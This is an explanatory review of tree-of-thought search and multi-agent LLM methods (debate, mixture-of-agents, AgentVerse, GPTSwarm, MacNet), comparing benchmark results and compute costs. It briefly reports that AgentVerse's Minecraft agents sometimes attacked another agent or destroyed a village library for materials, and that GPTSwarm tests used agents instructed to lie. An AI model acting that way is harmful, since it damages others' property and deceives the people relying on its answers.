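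Volume, though, measures what could influence an answer, whether or not it improves the answer. The analysis assumes every thought costs the same, but a call that merges several thoughts must include them all in its prompt. It also leaves out one way branches of a tree affect each other, since the program compares their scores to decide which to keep.

### Can a model score its own partial work?

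Tree search depends on the scores being good enough to separate promising states from hopeless ones. In the Game of 24 they don't have to be very good. Wang, Jain and colleagues tried different combinations of models for proposing and scoring steps:

| Proposes steps | Scores states | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 76% | $1.60 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 72% | $0.34 |
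| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 38% | not stated |

Using the weaker model to score states lost only four points and cut the cost by almost 80%, but using it to propose steps halved the success rate. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern, with success rates of 64% when GPT-3.5 scored states and 31% when it proposed steps. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) likewise attributes larger models' success to better generation rather than better discrimination. Some scoring is still necessary, because accuracy fell steeply when Wang, Jain and colleagues discarded states at random. It also fell when GPT-4 scored each state once instead of three times.

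Crosswords were harder to score. Yao and colleagues used depth-first search on 20 five-by-five crosswords, abandoning a branch whenever the model judged that a remaining clue had become impossible to fill. Tree search got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for chain-of-thought, and completed four of the 20 puzzles. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct entries because it didn't recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". Without pruning, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, including three that the pruned search had missed, but it returned only one of these as its answer and got only 41.5% of the words right. Pruning therefore helped overall, even though it removed some correct solutions. Without backtracking, the search got 20% of the words right, but it was limited to 20 steps instead of 100, which may explain some of the loss.

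On ordinary questions, GPT-4 was poor at judging its own answers. When Wang, Jain and colleagues asked it whether its finished answers to GSM8K problems were right, it accepted 99.2% of the correct ones but rejected only 15.6% of the wrong ones. It rejected 46.1% of the wrong answers on the harder MATH problems and 2.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Asking it to reason before judging made almost no difference in a small test. A model that accepts most wrong answers gives a search little guidance, although the study tested complete answers rather than partial ones, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

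The Game of 24 is unusually favourable to search in other ways too. The three operations allow at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences, so a simple program can try them all almost instantly. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) calculates that a standard planning method could discard 88.2% of the game's states on average. Every puzzle also takes exactly three steps. For most problems the number of steps isn't known in advance, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) points out that presetting it can make the model reason for too long or stop too soon.

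### Equal budgets and newer tests

Wang, Jain and colleagues compared methods given the same number of calls or tokens. On five sets of maths and general questions, self-consistency usually did at least as well as more elaborate methods such as debate. They tested tree search only on the Game of 24, where it kept a large lead with GPT-4 at equal budgets. Self-consistency soon stopped improving with more samples, so a bigger budget wouldn't have helped it much. With GPT-3.5, however, self-consistency beat tree search by a considerable margin. With both models, self-consistency chose its answer by majority vote, although answers to the puzzle are easy to check.

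More recent tests have mostly used small open models. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran two newer tree searches, DPTS and SSDP, on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. DPTS, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, repeatedly extends branches towards an answer and uses the results to update its estimates of which earlier steps were promising. SSDP saves tokens by merging branches whose text looks similar. The table shows how often each search produced a complete answer, right or wrong, with a budget of 3,000 or 10,000 output tokens per problem.

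| Benchmark | Model | DPTS, 3,000 | DPTS, 10,000 | SSDP, 3,000 | SSDP, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3B | 29.4% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 26.0% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 50.0% | 69.7% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K | 8B | 67.4% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 93.6% |

DPTS uses much of a small token budget exploring before its estimates become reliable. Larger budgets raised its accuracy on MATH-500 with the 3-billion-parameter model from 23.4% to 45.5%. SSDP permanently discards the branches it merges into others, so it often ran out of branches and used only about 2,000 tokens on average, whatever the budget.

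On GSM8K with the smaller Llama, SSDP solved 23.7% of problems and DPTS solved 28.4%. Both scores are below the 39% that Yang and colleagues' much smaller Qwen model reached on a GSM8K sample without search. The models and prompts differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a badly suited search can do worse than no search.

Broader comparisons have so far added little evidence about tree search. *Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) included tree-of-thought among 18 baseline methods on 30 benchmarks, using Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters. Its headline results compare its own system with whichever baseline did best on each benchmark's training questions, so they don't show how tree search performed.

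### Searching inside one chain

A reasoning model can do a kind of search within a single response by writing out one approach, rejecting it and starting another. This requires no outside program to hold the search tree, and the designer doesn't have to define the steps in advance. But the abandoned attempts stay in the context, and the model has to write them one after another, so this kind of search can be slow.

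Training can also make an explicit tree unnecessary for a particular kind of puzzle. *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with other target numbers. With a single greedy chain, the trained model solved 57.4% of new Countdown puzzles and 42% of Game of 24 puzzles. Tree-of-thought on the same base model solved 28.6% and 24%, and on Countdown it used about 300 times as much computation as the single chain, by the paper's measure. Because the training puzzles were very similar to the test puzzles, the single chain might not do as well on unfamiliar problems.

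Models can backtrack even when they don't write out their reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through internal numerical states instead of text. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one multiple-choice answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong answer that was most similar in meaning to the question. This suggests that the model was correcting superficial first guesses. But only 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer, and the questions on which the model switched may have differed from the others in difficulty.

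Whether backtracking is a better use of computation than independent parallel attempts seems to depend on the puzzle. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025) compared the two using the same amount of computation, and found that backtracking within one long chain did better on Sudoku but worse on Countdown. They argue that backtracking can do harm because training on fixed examples of search can teach a model an inefficient strategy, and because training it to write out every step can make it less likely to do some of the reasoning internally.

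## The case for teams of agents

A model that searches or backtracks still has to detect its own mistakes, and it often fails to. GPT-4 accepted most of its wrong answers when Wang, Jain and colleagues asked it to check them. Voting also fails when most of the samples contain the same mistake. Advocates of multi-agent systems argue that a second agent is more likely to catch such mistakes. Its context doesn't include the reasoning that misled the first agent, and the designer can give it a different role, such as looking for errors. The first agent can then revise its answer, so a team can reach an answer that none of its members gave at first, which voting can't do.

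### Debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed one of the simplest ways for agents to communicate:

1. Several copies of a model answer the question independently.
2. The program shows each copy the others' answers and asks it for an updated answer.
3. The program repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

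In one of their examples, the agents had to count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent set up the algebra wrongly and answered 225. The other worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly answered 595. After reading this solution, the first agent accepted the 140 rubies but subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. After one more exchange, it also answered 595.

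Their main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds, with 100 problems per task. In the arithmetic task, the models evaluate an expression with six numbers.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% | 63.9% |
| One agent that criticises and revises its answer | 72.1% | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% | not tested |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 71.1% |

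Debate beat voting by 12.8 points on arithmetic, a gap unlikely to be due to chance, but by only four problems on GSM8K. Du and colleagues left voting out of the MMLU test because they considered the answers hard to compare, although votes for multiple-choice letters are easy to count.

Du and colleagues found that an agent that criticised its own answer did slightly worse than a single answer on GSM8K and MMLU, while agents that read each other's answers did better. In some cases, every agent was wrong at first and the group still reached the correct answer. Variety among the agents may also help. Giving them different personas, such as a doctor and a mathematician, raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%. In a test on 20 GSM8K problems, Google's Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and the two solved 17 by debating.

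Du and colleagues found that debating agents agreed quickly, and that some debates ended with all of them confident in a wrong answer. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better results. On arithmetic, accuracy rose with more agents and with more rounds, up to about four rounds.

Debate also costs more than a vote among the same number of agents. If the first answers count as a round, as they do in the paper's illustrations, three agents debating for two rounds make six calls, twice as many as a vote over three answers. In *GPTSwarm*, Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a debate on MMLU with six GPT-4-Turbo agents, three of which were told to give wrong answers. The debate used 1.69 million input tokens and 0.53 million output tokens and cost $32.80, or about 21 cents per question if it used the same 153 questions as their other MMLU tests.

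### Mixture-of-agents

A mixture-of-agents passes answers through layers, whereas in a debate each agent revises its own answer. Agents in the first layer, the "proposers", answer independently. Every agent in the next layer reads all the answers and writes a new one, and a single "aggregator" writes the final answer. With six proposers and one aggregator, this takes seven calls, and the aggregator reads six answers.

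*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this design to combine different models. With only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a system's response to a reference response, so this is evidence about general helpfulness more than about correct reasoning. The aggregator also did much better when it wrote a new answer than when it picked one of the proposals, which supports the idea that a team can do more than select its best member's answer.

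The main drawback is that users wait longer for the first word, because the aggregator can't start until the earlier layers have finished. Together AI, which released the system, acknowledges this delay. Mixing models may also be unnecessary. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) reports a leading AlpacaEval score with one strong model as both proposer and aggregator, and notes that weaker proposers lower the quality of the result.

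### AutoGPT is one agent

Neither of these patterns needs tools. AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in 2023 as "an autonomous GPT-4 experiment", gives a model tools and lets it work towards a goal with little supervision. It runs in a loop:

1. The model reads the goal and its memory of earlier steps, and plans the next subtask.
2. It chooses a tool, such as a web search, and writes the input for it.
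3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the memory.
4. The model judges whether it has reached the goal. If it hasn't, the loop starts again.

AutoGPT is a single agent because one model instance makes all the decisions and no other agent reads its output. To find the cheapest of three hotels, for example, the model might search for each price in turn, save the results and then compare them. Zhuge and colleagues classify AutoGPT as a single agent, but it often appears in lists of multi-agent systems. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of a multi-agent system.

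Early results for this loop were poor. On GAIA, a set of questions that people find fairly simple but that often require web browsing or reading files, AutoGPT answered 4.9% correctly. GPT-4 without plugins answered 6.1%, and GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose for each question answered 14.6%. AutoGPT's results are therefore weak evidence for or against teams.

### AgentVerse recruits a team for each task

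AgentVerse does use several agents, and it tries to choose suitable ones automatically. Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *AgentVerse*, modelled it on the way groups of people solve problems. It has four stages:

1. **Recruitment.** A "recruiter" agent reads the task and writes a description of each expert it wants. The program turns each description into the prompt for a new agent.
2. **Joint decision.** In the "vertical" arrangement, one agent proposes a solution, the others review it, and the first agent revises. In the "horizontal" arrangement, the agents discuss the task in turn and the program combines their decisions.
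3. **Execution.** The agents carry out the decision, for example by running code or searching the web.
4. **Evaluation.** Another agent, or a person, compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, its feedback goes back to the recruiter, which can change the team.

Chen, Su and colleagues compared an ordinary chain of thought with two settings that had all four stages. The "solo" setting had only one agent in the decision stage, and the "group" setting had several. The scores for HumanEval and MGSM, a translated set of GSM8K problems used here in English, are percentages of correct answers. The conversation score is how often GPT-4 preferred the system's reply to a human one, and the writing score is the percentage of required concepts that the text included.

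| Task | GPT-3.5: chain / solo / group | GPT-4: chain / solo / group |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81.6 / 81.1 / 85.1 | 95.4 / 95.8 / 96.8 |
| Writing | 76.6 / 93.6 / 92.3 | 95.9 / 99.0 / 99.1 |
| Maths (MGSM) | 80.4 / 82.4 / 80.8 | 95.2 / 96.0 / 95.2 |
| Logic puzzles | not reported | 59.5 / 64.0 / 66.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 73.8 / 74.4 / 75.6 | 83.5 / 87.2 / 89.0 |

The group scored higher than the solo version in six of the nine comparisons and lower in three, usually by less than two points. With GPT-4 on HumanEval, the 1.8-point difference amounts to three of the benchmark's 164 problems. On MGSM the solo version did better with both models. The solo version also has a recruiter and an evaluator, so these comparisons measure the effect of extra discussion, not of the whole framework.

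Most of the larger gains came with the step from chain of thought to the solo version, and some of them probably came from checks by ordinary code, which a single agent could also use. In the writing task, a program listed the concepts missing from the text and gave the list to the evaluator, which helps explain why GPT-3.5 improved by 17 points. For GPT-4 on HumanEval, an extra agent wrote unit tests and the program ran them.

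Criticism from other agents sometimes introduced errors. In the GPT-3.5 group, about 10% of the errors on MGSM, or roughly five of the 250 problems, arose when an agent with the right answer changed it because of another agent's wrong feedback. That is enough to account for the group solving four fewer problems than the solo version. Chen, Su and colleagues limited the maths teams to two agents because more reviewers produced more mistaken criticism. They did not see the problem with GPT-4, so stronger models may be less likely to accept wrong feedback.

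The most impressive result was on tasks with tools. Chen, Su and colleagues wrote ten requests that each needed at least two tools, such as a web browser and a code interpreter. AgentVerse completed nine, while a single agent using ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with tool calls, completed three. One request was for the rules of the Game of 24, a tested program to solve it, and some similar games. The single agent left out the similar games. One member of the AgentVerse team did too, but the evaluator flagged the omission and the team added the games in the next round.

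This result fits the argument that separate agents catch each other's omissions. In six of its seven failures, the single agent stopped before it had met all the requirements. But the single agent had no evaluator to make it continue, and Chen, Su and colleagues did not report a solo AgentVerse score for these tasks. The team's advantage could have come mainly from the final check and the extra attempts. The sample is also small, and the researchers judged the answers themselves.

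AgentVerse argues that benchmarks miss some benefits of teams. A calculator program written by a group of agents, for example, had a better interface and handled errors better than one written by a single agent. In the game Minecraft, agents offered to help each other and brought a distracted teammate back to the task. But occasionally an agent attacked another agent or destroyed a village library to get materials.

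### GPTSwarm learns who talks to whom

AgentVerse's designers chose its communication patterns in advance, whereas Zhuge and colleagues wanted a program to learn such patterns. Their system, GPTSwarm, represents each operation, such as a model call or a web search, as a node in a graph. An edge from one node to another passes the first node's output to the second. A group of connected nodes makes up an agent, and edges between agents join them into a "swarm". The graph can't contain loops, so the program can run each node after all the nodes that feed into it have finished.

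With $d$ possible edges between agents, there are up to $2^d$ graphs, too many to test. GPTSwarm instead gives each possible edge a probability $\theta_j$ and adjusts these probabilities with a policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. It samples $M$ graphs $G_1, \dots, G_M$, runs each one on a problem, and gives it a score $\hat{u}(G_i)$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then it updates all the probabilities together:

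$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{u}(G_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_i).$$

Here $p_\theta(G_i)$ is the probability of sampling that graph, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If we ignore the rule against loops, the gradient for one edge is $1/\theta_j$ if the graph includes the edge and $-1/(1-\theta_j)$ if it doesn't. The update therefore raises the probability of edges that appear in high-scoring graphs and lowers the probability of edges missing from them.

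Suppose an edge has probability 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the program samples four graphs. Two graphs include the edge, and both give correct answers. One of the two graphs without it also gives a correct answer. The contributions are 2, 2, −2 and 0, which add up to 2, so the probability rises by 0.1 × 2/4 = 0.05, to 0.55. With so few samples, the increase could easily be luck, so the program needs many updates. On MMLU, Zhuge and colleagues used 200 updates with four graphs each.

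When half of the agents were instructed to lie on MMLU questions, GPTSwarm learned to ignore them, and accuracy returned to about the level of one honest agent. With three honest agents and three liars, it scored 83.0%, while ordinary debate scored 57.5%. GPTSwarm cost $5.32 to optimise and $1.82 to run, compared with $32.80 for debate. However, few real systems contain deliberate liars, and the honest agents working together did no better than a single agent. Zhuge and colleagues attribute this to the agents' identical prompts. Seven agents with different roles, such as botanist or journalist, improved on the single agent by 2.1% (± 1.1).

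On 20 small crosswords, learning the edges raised GPT-3.5's share of correct words from 46.5% to 57.5%. To check whether the gain came only from more connections, Zhuge and colleagues tested random graphs with the same average number of edges, which scored 51.0%. This is a useful control for computation, but the remaining 6.5-point difference is about the size of its standard error. The researchers also used the same 20 puzzles for learning and testing, and they scored the best solution that any part of the graph returned, which can't be identified without an answer key.

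GPTSwarm's largest coding gain came from improving a single agent's prompts. It added examples of successful work to the prompt at each node, which raised the agent's HumanEval score from 76% to 88%. It chose these examples using the benchmark's own problems.

Their GAIA results show the effect of team size more directly. These teams used no learned edges, and combined the members' answers at the end:

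| System | Accuracy, easiest GAIA level | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent answering directly | 16.6% | 13 s |
| One tree-of-thought agent with tools | 25.7% | 71 s |
| Three such agents | 28.3% | 181 s |
| Five such agents | 29.1% | 291 s |
| Seven such agents | 30.6% | 415 s |

The tools and search added 9.1 points. Six more agents added another 4.9 points, or fewer than three of the 53 questions, and made the system take almost six times as long. People scored 94% in about the same time as the team of seven.

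Later tests cast doubt on how much the learned connections contribute. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found that GPTSwarm's edge learning did more to reduce the cost of a team than to improve its accuracy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in 13 of 38 test configurations, edge learning reassigned roles among the agents without changing the number of agents or edges.

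### MacNet and very large teams

Most multi-agent experiments use fewer than ten agents. In *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian and colleagues (2024) asked whether performance would keep improving with hundreds or thousands. Their system, MacNet, also arranges agents in a graph without loops, but puts agents on the edges as well as the nodes. An agent on a node is an "actor", which produces an "artifact" such as a multiple-choice answer, a story or a whole program. An agent on an edge is a "critic", which reviews one actor's artifact and tells the next actor how to improve it.

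In a chain, each actor passes its work to the next. This resembles the division of labour in MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems that imitate a software company. For example, in a chain of three actors writing a program, the first actor might write a draft. The first critic might point out that the program crashes on empty input, and the second actor would fix this. The second critic would review the new version, and the third actor would revise it again. When several edges lead to the same actor, that actor first combines the artifacts it receives.

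The number of agents depends heavily on the topology. A chain of four actors has three critics, making seven agents in all. A mesh has a critic between every pair of actors, so four actors need six critics and 64 actors need 2,016. This is how MacNet reaches more than a thousand agents with 64 nodes.

With so many conversations, the text that agents have to read could soon become too long for their context windows. MacNet therefore passes on only the finished artifact and drops the discussion behind it. Let $n$ be the number of actors in a mesh, $m$ the maximum number of exchanges between neighbouring agents, and $t$, $p$, $i$ and $s$ the lengths of the task, the role description, an instruction and an artifact. Qian and colleagues calculate how many tokens the last actor has to handle. If agents pass on whole conversations, the total is

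$$t + p + s + (2m-1)(i+s)\left(\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + 2(n-2)\right),$$

which grows in proportion to $n^2$. If they pass on only artifacts, it is

$$t + p + s + m(i+s)\big((n-1) + 2(n-2)\big),$$

which grows in proportion to $n$.

In a hypothetical case, the task is 200 tokens long, with a role description of 100, instructions of 100, artifacts of 500 and up to three exchanges. The rule cuts the last actor's load from 30,800 tokens to 13,400 with four actors, and from 6.4 million to about 337,000 with 64. This saving applies to only one agent. The total token use of a mesh still grows at least with the square of the number of actors, because the number of critics grows with that square.

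A disadvantage of the rule is that agents can't see why an earlier agent made a change. Qian and colleagues found that distant agents in deep networks sometimes undid earlier improvements.

### Checking MacNet's results

Using GPT-3.5, Qian and colleagues compared MacNet networks of about four actors with other methods. SRDD is a set of software-development tasks, and CommonGen-Hard requires coherent text that includes given concepts. Both use composite quality scores. The average covers all four benchmarks.

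| Method | MMLU | HumanEval | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 0.354 | 0.610 | 0.722 | 0.617 | 0.576 |
| AutoGPT | 0.449 | 0.481 | 0.735 | 0.597 | 0.566 |
| GPTSwarm | 0.237 | 0.497 | 0.710 | 0.622 | 0.516 |
| AgentVerse | 0.298 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.540 | 0.581 |
| MacNet, chain | 0.663 | 0.372 | 0.806 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| MacNet, star | 0.446 | 0.555 | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.627 |
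| MacNet, tree | 0.342 | 0.488 | 0.804 | 0.772 | 0.602 |
| MacNet, mesh | 0.683 | 0.512 | 0.779 | 0.553 | 0.632 |
| MacNet, layers | 0.278 | 0.494 | 0.762 | 0.718 | 0.563 |
| MacNet, random graph | 0.688 | 0.524 | 0.805 | 0.591 | 0.652 |

On average, five of the six MacNet networks beat every other method, but the MMLU scores are hard to believe. GPTSwarm scored 0.237, no better than guessing among four options, and chain-of-thought scored 0.354. Both scores are far too low for GPT-3.5. Du and colleagues measured 63.9% for a single GPT-3.5 agent on 100 MMLU questions, and Li, Zhang and colleagues measured 59% with one sample. The systems might often have failed to give their answer as a letter the scoring program could recognise. This could also explain why MacNet's own MMLU scores range from 0.278 to 0.688 depending only on how the agents are connected.

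If chain-of-thought had scored 0.639 on MMLU, with everything else unchanged, its average would be 0.647, higher than every MacNet network except the random graph, at 0.652. Correcting only one method is unfair to the others, some of which probably have the same problem. But the MacNet networks with the best MMLU scores, at 66% to 69%, do only slightly better than GPT-3.5 alone did in other researchers' tests, and no better than the 70% that Li, Zhang and colleagues reached by voting.

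On HumanEval, all six MacNet networks scored below chain-of-thought. MacNet's chain network scored only 0.372, so repeated criticism seems to have made many working programs worse, or at least harder for the tests to run. AgentVerse scored highest, at 0.726, close to the 0.756 in its own paper.

The evidence for MacNet is stronger on the two open-ended benchmarks. Every MacNet network beat chain-of-thought on SRDD, by 4 to 8 points, and the tree network gained 15.5 points on CommonGen-Hard. A critic can improve many features of a long program or story, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. Removing the agents' role descriptions lowered average performance by 3.67%, which suggests that the roles also helped. However, larger networks produced much longer outputs, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that longer outputs can score better on some of their measures.

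The methods compared also use different amounts of computation. A chain of four actors needs at least six interactions, while chain-of-thought can take one call. Qian and colleagues say they also gave the baseline methods more calls, and that majority voting improved performance by only 0.9%, levelling off at about eight agents. They give no detailed results for this test. The gain is surprisingly small, given that voting over 40 samples raised GPT-3.5's MMLU score by 11 points in Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

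A newer comparison supports part of what Qian and colleagues say about topology. Wu and colleagues tested several simple arrangements of agents on nine benchmarks of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Random graphs averaged 78.9% and complete graphs, which connect all the agents, averaged 78.6%. Trees averaged 76.7%, stars 76.0% and chains 75.3%. Self-consistency averaged 76.3% and a single chain of thought 76.1%, so sparse teams added little or nothing, while densely connected ones gained two to three points. The largest difference was on HumanEval, where debate scored 85.2%, self-consistency 75.8% and chain-of-thought 74.1%. These scores are stronger evidence for communication than MacNet's because the baselines are more plausible, but the comparison doesn't equalize token use.

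### Does quality keep growing with the number of agents?

Qian and colleagues also increased the number of actors from one to 64, doubling it each time. They report that average quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, following a logistic curve:

$$f(n) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log n - \alpha)}} + \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the starting level, $\gamma$ the total possible gain, $\beta$ the steepness of the rise and $\alpha$ its midpoint on the logarithmic scale. They call this a "collaborative scaling law" and suggest that about 16 actors is a reasonable size. Even by their own account, most networks stopped improving fairly early, at around a hundred agents, counting critics.

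The evidence doesn't firmly support calling the curve a "law". Each topology has only seven network sizes, and the curve has four adjustable parameters, so many other S-shaped curves would probably also fit. The quality score is also the average that includes the doubtful MMLU results. If formatting problems lowered the scores of the smallest networks, some of the rise could come from fixing the format rather than from better reasoning.

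Their explanation is that larger networks raise more kinds of issue. Most critics mention common problems, such as a missing feature, but a few notice rare ones. If each critic has probability $p$ of raising a particular issue, the probability that at least one of $k$ critics raises it is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If one critic in a hundred would notice an issue, the chance that at least one critic notices it is about 6% with the six critics of a four-actor mesh, and 70% with the 120 critics of a 16-actor mesh. Actors followed 93% of the critics' suggestions, so a rare comment had a good chance of improving the work if it was useful, but could just as easily damage it if it was mistaken.

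The formula doesn't require the agents to communicate. A hundred independent reviews of the same draft would be just as likely to include the rare comment if each had the same chance of raising it. Communication lets the agents build the comment into the next draft, where later critics can respond to the change.

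## The case that extra computation explains the gain

Sceptics think that most of a team's gain, like the rare comments from MacNet's critics, could come without any communication. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A team of $K$ agents that talks for $T$ rounds makes about $KT$ model calls, but researchers often compare it with a single greedy answer.
2. More samples and longer reasoning raise accuracy even when no agent reads another's work.
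3. The team's gain over a single answer therefore mixes the effect of communication with the effect of extra computation.
4. If every agent starts from the same prompt, their messages can't contain information about the answer that the prompt lacks.
5. So one model should do at least as well if it spends the same computation on independent samples or a longer chain of thought.

Comparing a multi-agent system with a single answer from one model clearly mixes the effect of collaboration with the effect of extra computation. GPT-3.5 gained 12 points on GSM8K just from voting over 40 samples. The conclusion that extra computation explains the gain is less certain, because it depends on how well models use the information they have.

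### Splitting the gain in two

*PACE*, which proposes rules for comparing teams with single models, writes the mixture as an identity. Let $p_{\text{team}}$ be the team's accuracy, $p_{\text{one}}$ the accuracy of one greedy answer, and $f$ the highest accuracy that any method without communication could reach on the team's budget. Then

$$p_{\text{team}} - p_{\text{one}} = \underbrace{(f - p_{\text{one}})}_{\text{extra computation}} + \underbrace{(p_{\text{team}} - f)}_{\text{coordination}}.$$

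In methods without communication, no model call reads the output of a separate line of reasoning, and a fixed rule chooses the final answer. These methods include a vote over samples, one long chain of thought, and a vote over several long chains. If a model reads five samples and writes a combined answer, that counts as communication.

*PACE* gives a hypothetical example in which one greedy answer is right 60% of the time, a vote over three samples 68%, and a two-round debate among three agents 70%. The debate uses about as many tokens as seven independent samples, and a vote over those seven would be right 72% of the time. The debate's ten-point gain over the single answer therefore consists of +12 points from extra computation and −2 from coordination. The debate is more accurate than a single answer or a three-sample vote, but less accurate than a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

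The identity holds whatever the numbers are, because $f$ cancels, so it can't show by itself which effect is larger. Nobody can measure $f$ directly, since it refers to the best possible method. Researchers can only test particular baselines, and the best method might outperform all of them.

If a baseline without coordination matches a multi-agent team while using no more computation, coordination has gained nothing over what independent computation could do. A higher score for the team is weaker evidence. It is informative only if the baseline was allowed at least as much computation, and even then another baseline might have beaten the team. Voting over the agents' first answers, before they read each other's work, provides a baseline with no extra model calls.

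### How many samples a debate is worth

To give a baseline the same budget, researchers need to know how many independent samples cost as much as one debate. Suppose a sample consists of a prompt of $c$ tokens and a completion of $\ell$ tokens. In a debate, each of the $K$ agents reads the prompt and writes a completion in each of the $T$ rounds, which takes $KT(c+\ell)$ tokens. After the first round, each agent also reads the latest messages from the other $K-1$ agents, which adds $(T-1)K(K-1)\ell$. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the formula in *PACE*:

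$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}.$$

Here $r$ is the completion's share of a sample's tokens. It is close to 1 for a short question with a long solution, and close to 0 for a long document with a short answer. The table uses $r = 0.5$.

| Debate | Model calls | Samples with equal tokens | Same, if agents reread all earlier messages | Samples with equal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
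| 3 agents, 2 rounds | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 5 agents, 3 rounds | 15 | 35 | 52.5 | 21.7 |

The calculation is $6 + 1 \times 3 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 9$ for three agents and two rounds, and $15 + 2 \times 5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 35$ for five agents and three rounds. The fourth column instead uses $KT + \tfrac{1}{2}K^2T(T-1)r$, for debates in which each agent rereads every message from every earlier round, including its own. The last column assumes that agents read only the latest messages and that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they do for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the extra tokens in a debate are input, so the debate looks less wasteful when measured in money than in tokens.

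In the earlier example of a five-agent debate with a 200-token question and 500-token answers, $r$ is 0.71, so the ten calls use as many tokens as 24 independent samples.

Measurements of token use and running time are consistent with this explanation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a debate of three agents over three rounds with nine independent samples. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long, because the agents reread a growing transcript. In one of the debates in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents based on Llama 3.1 8B read about 15,300 tokens per problem and wrote about 2,500.

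*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) argues that nine samples are too few for a fair comparison with three agents over three rounds, so it gives the voting methods more samples. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give the single agent and the team the same number of thinking tokens and match nothing else. This favours teams in one respect, because the tokens they read in messages don't count towards the limit. But the team still has to divide its thinking tokens. If five workers share 1,000, each gets 200, while the single agent can use all 1,000 on one chain of reasoning.

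### Why messages can't add information

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do at least as well. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning, and $M$ the messages that a team derives from $C$. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Since $M$ is produced from $C$ alone, a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality gives

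$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M).$$

Suppose a model has to find out which of two bridges is older, and its documents show that one opened in 1931 and the other in 1937. One agent reads the documents and reports only that both bridges opened in the 1930s. An agent that sees only this report has to guess, while one that sees the documents can always answer correctly.

Tran and Kiela extend this to error rates. The lowest achievable error rate with $C$ is never higher than with $M$, because an agent that has $C$ could write $M$ for itself, apply the best possible rule for answering from it, and be right just as often. The agent might do better by using details that $M$ leaves out.

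In most debates, agents see the original question as well as each other's messages. *PACE* gives a similar theorem for this case. If all the agents receive the same evidence and get no outside feedback, the transcript of their debate adds no information about the answer beyond that evidence, so an ideal reader who has the evidence would do equally well without the transcript.

### Real models are not ideal readers

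The theorem is of little use for predicting what a real model will do. A GSM8K question already determines its answer, so an ideal reader would need no chain of thought, extra samples or debate. Yet PaLM's accuracy more than tripled when it wrote out its reasoning. The extra text helped the model work out what the question implied, even though it added no information about the answer.

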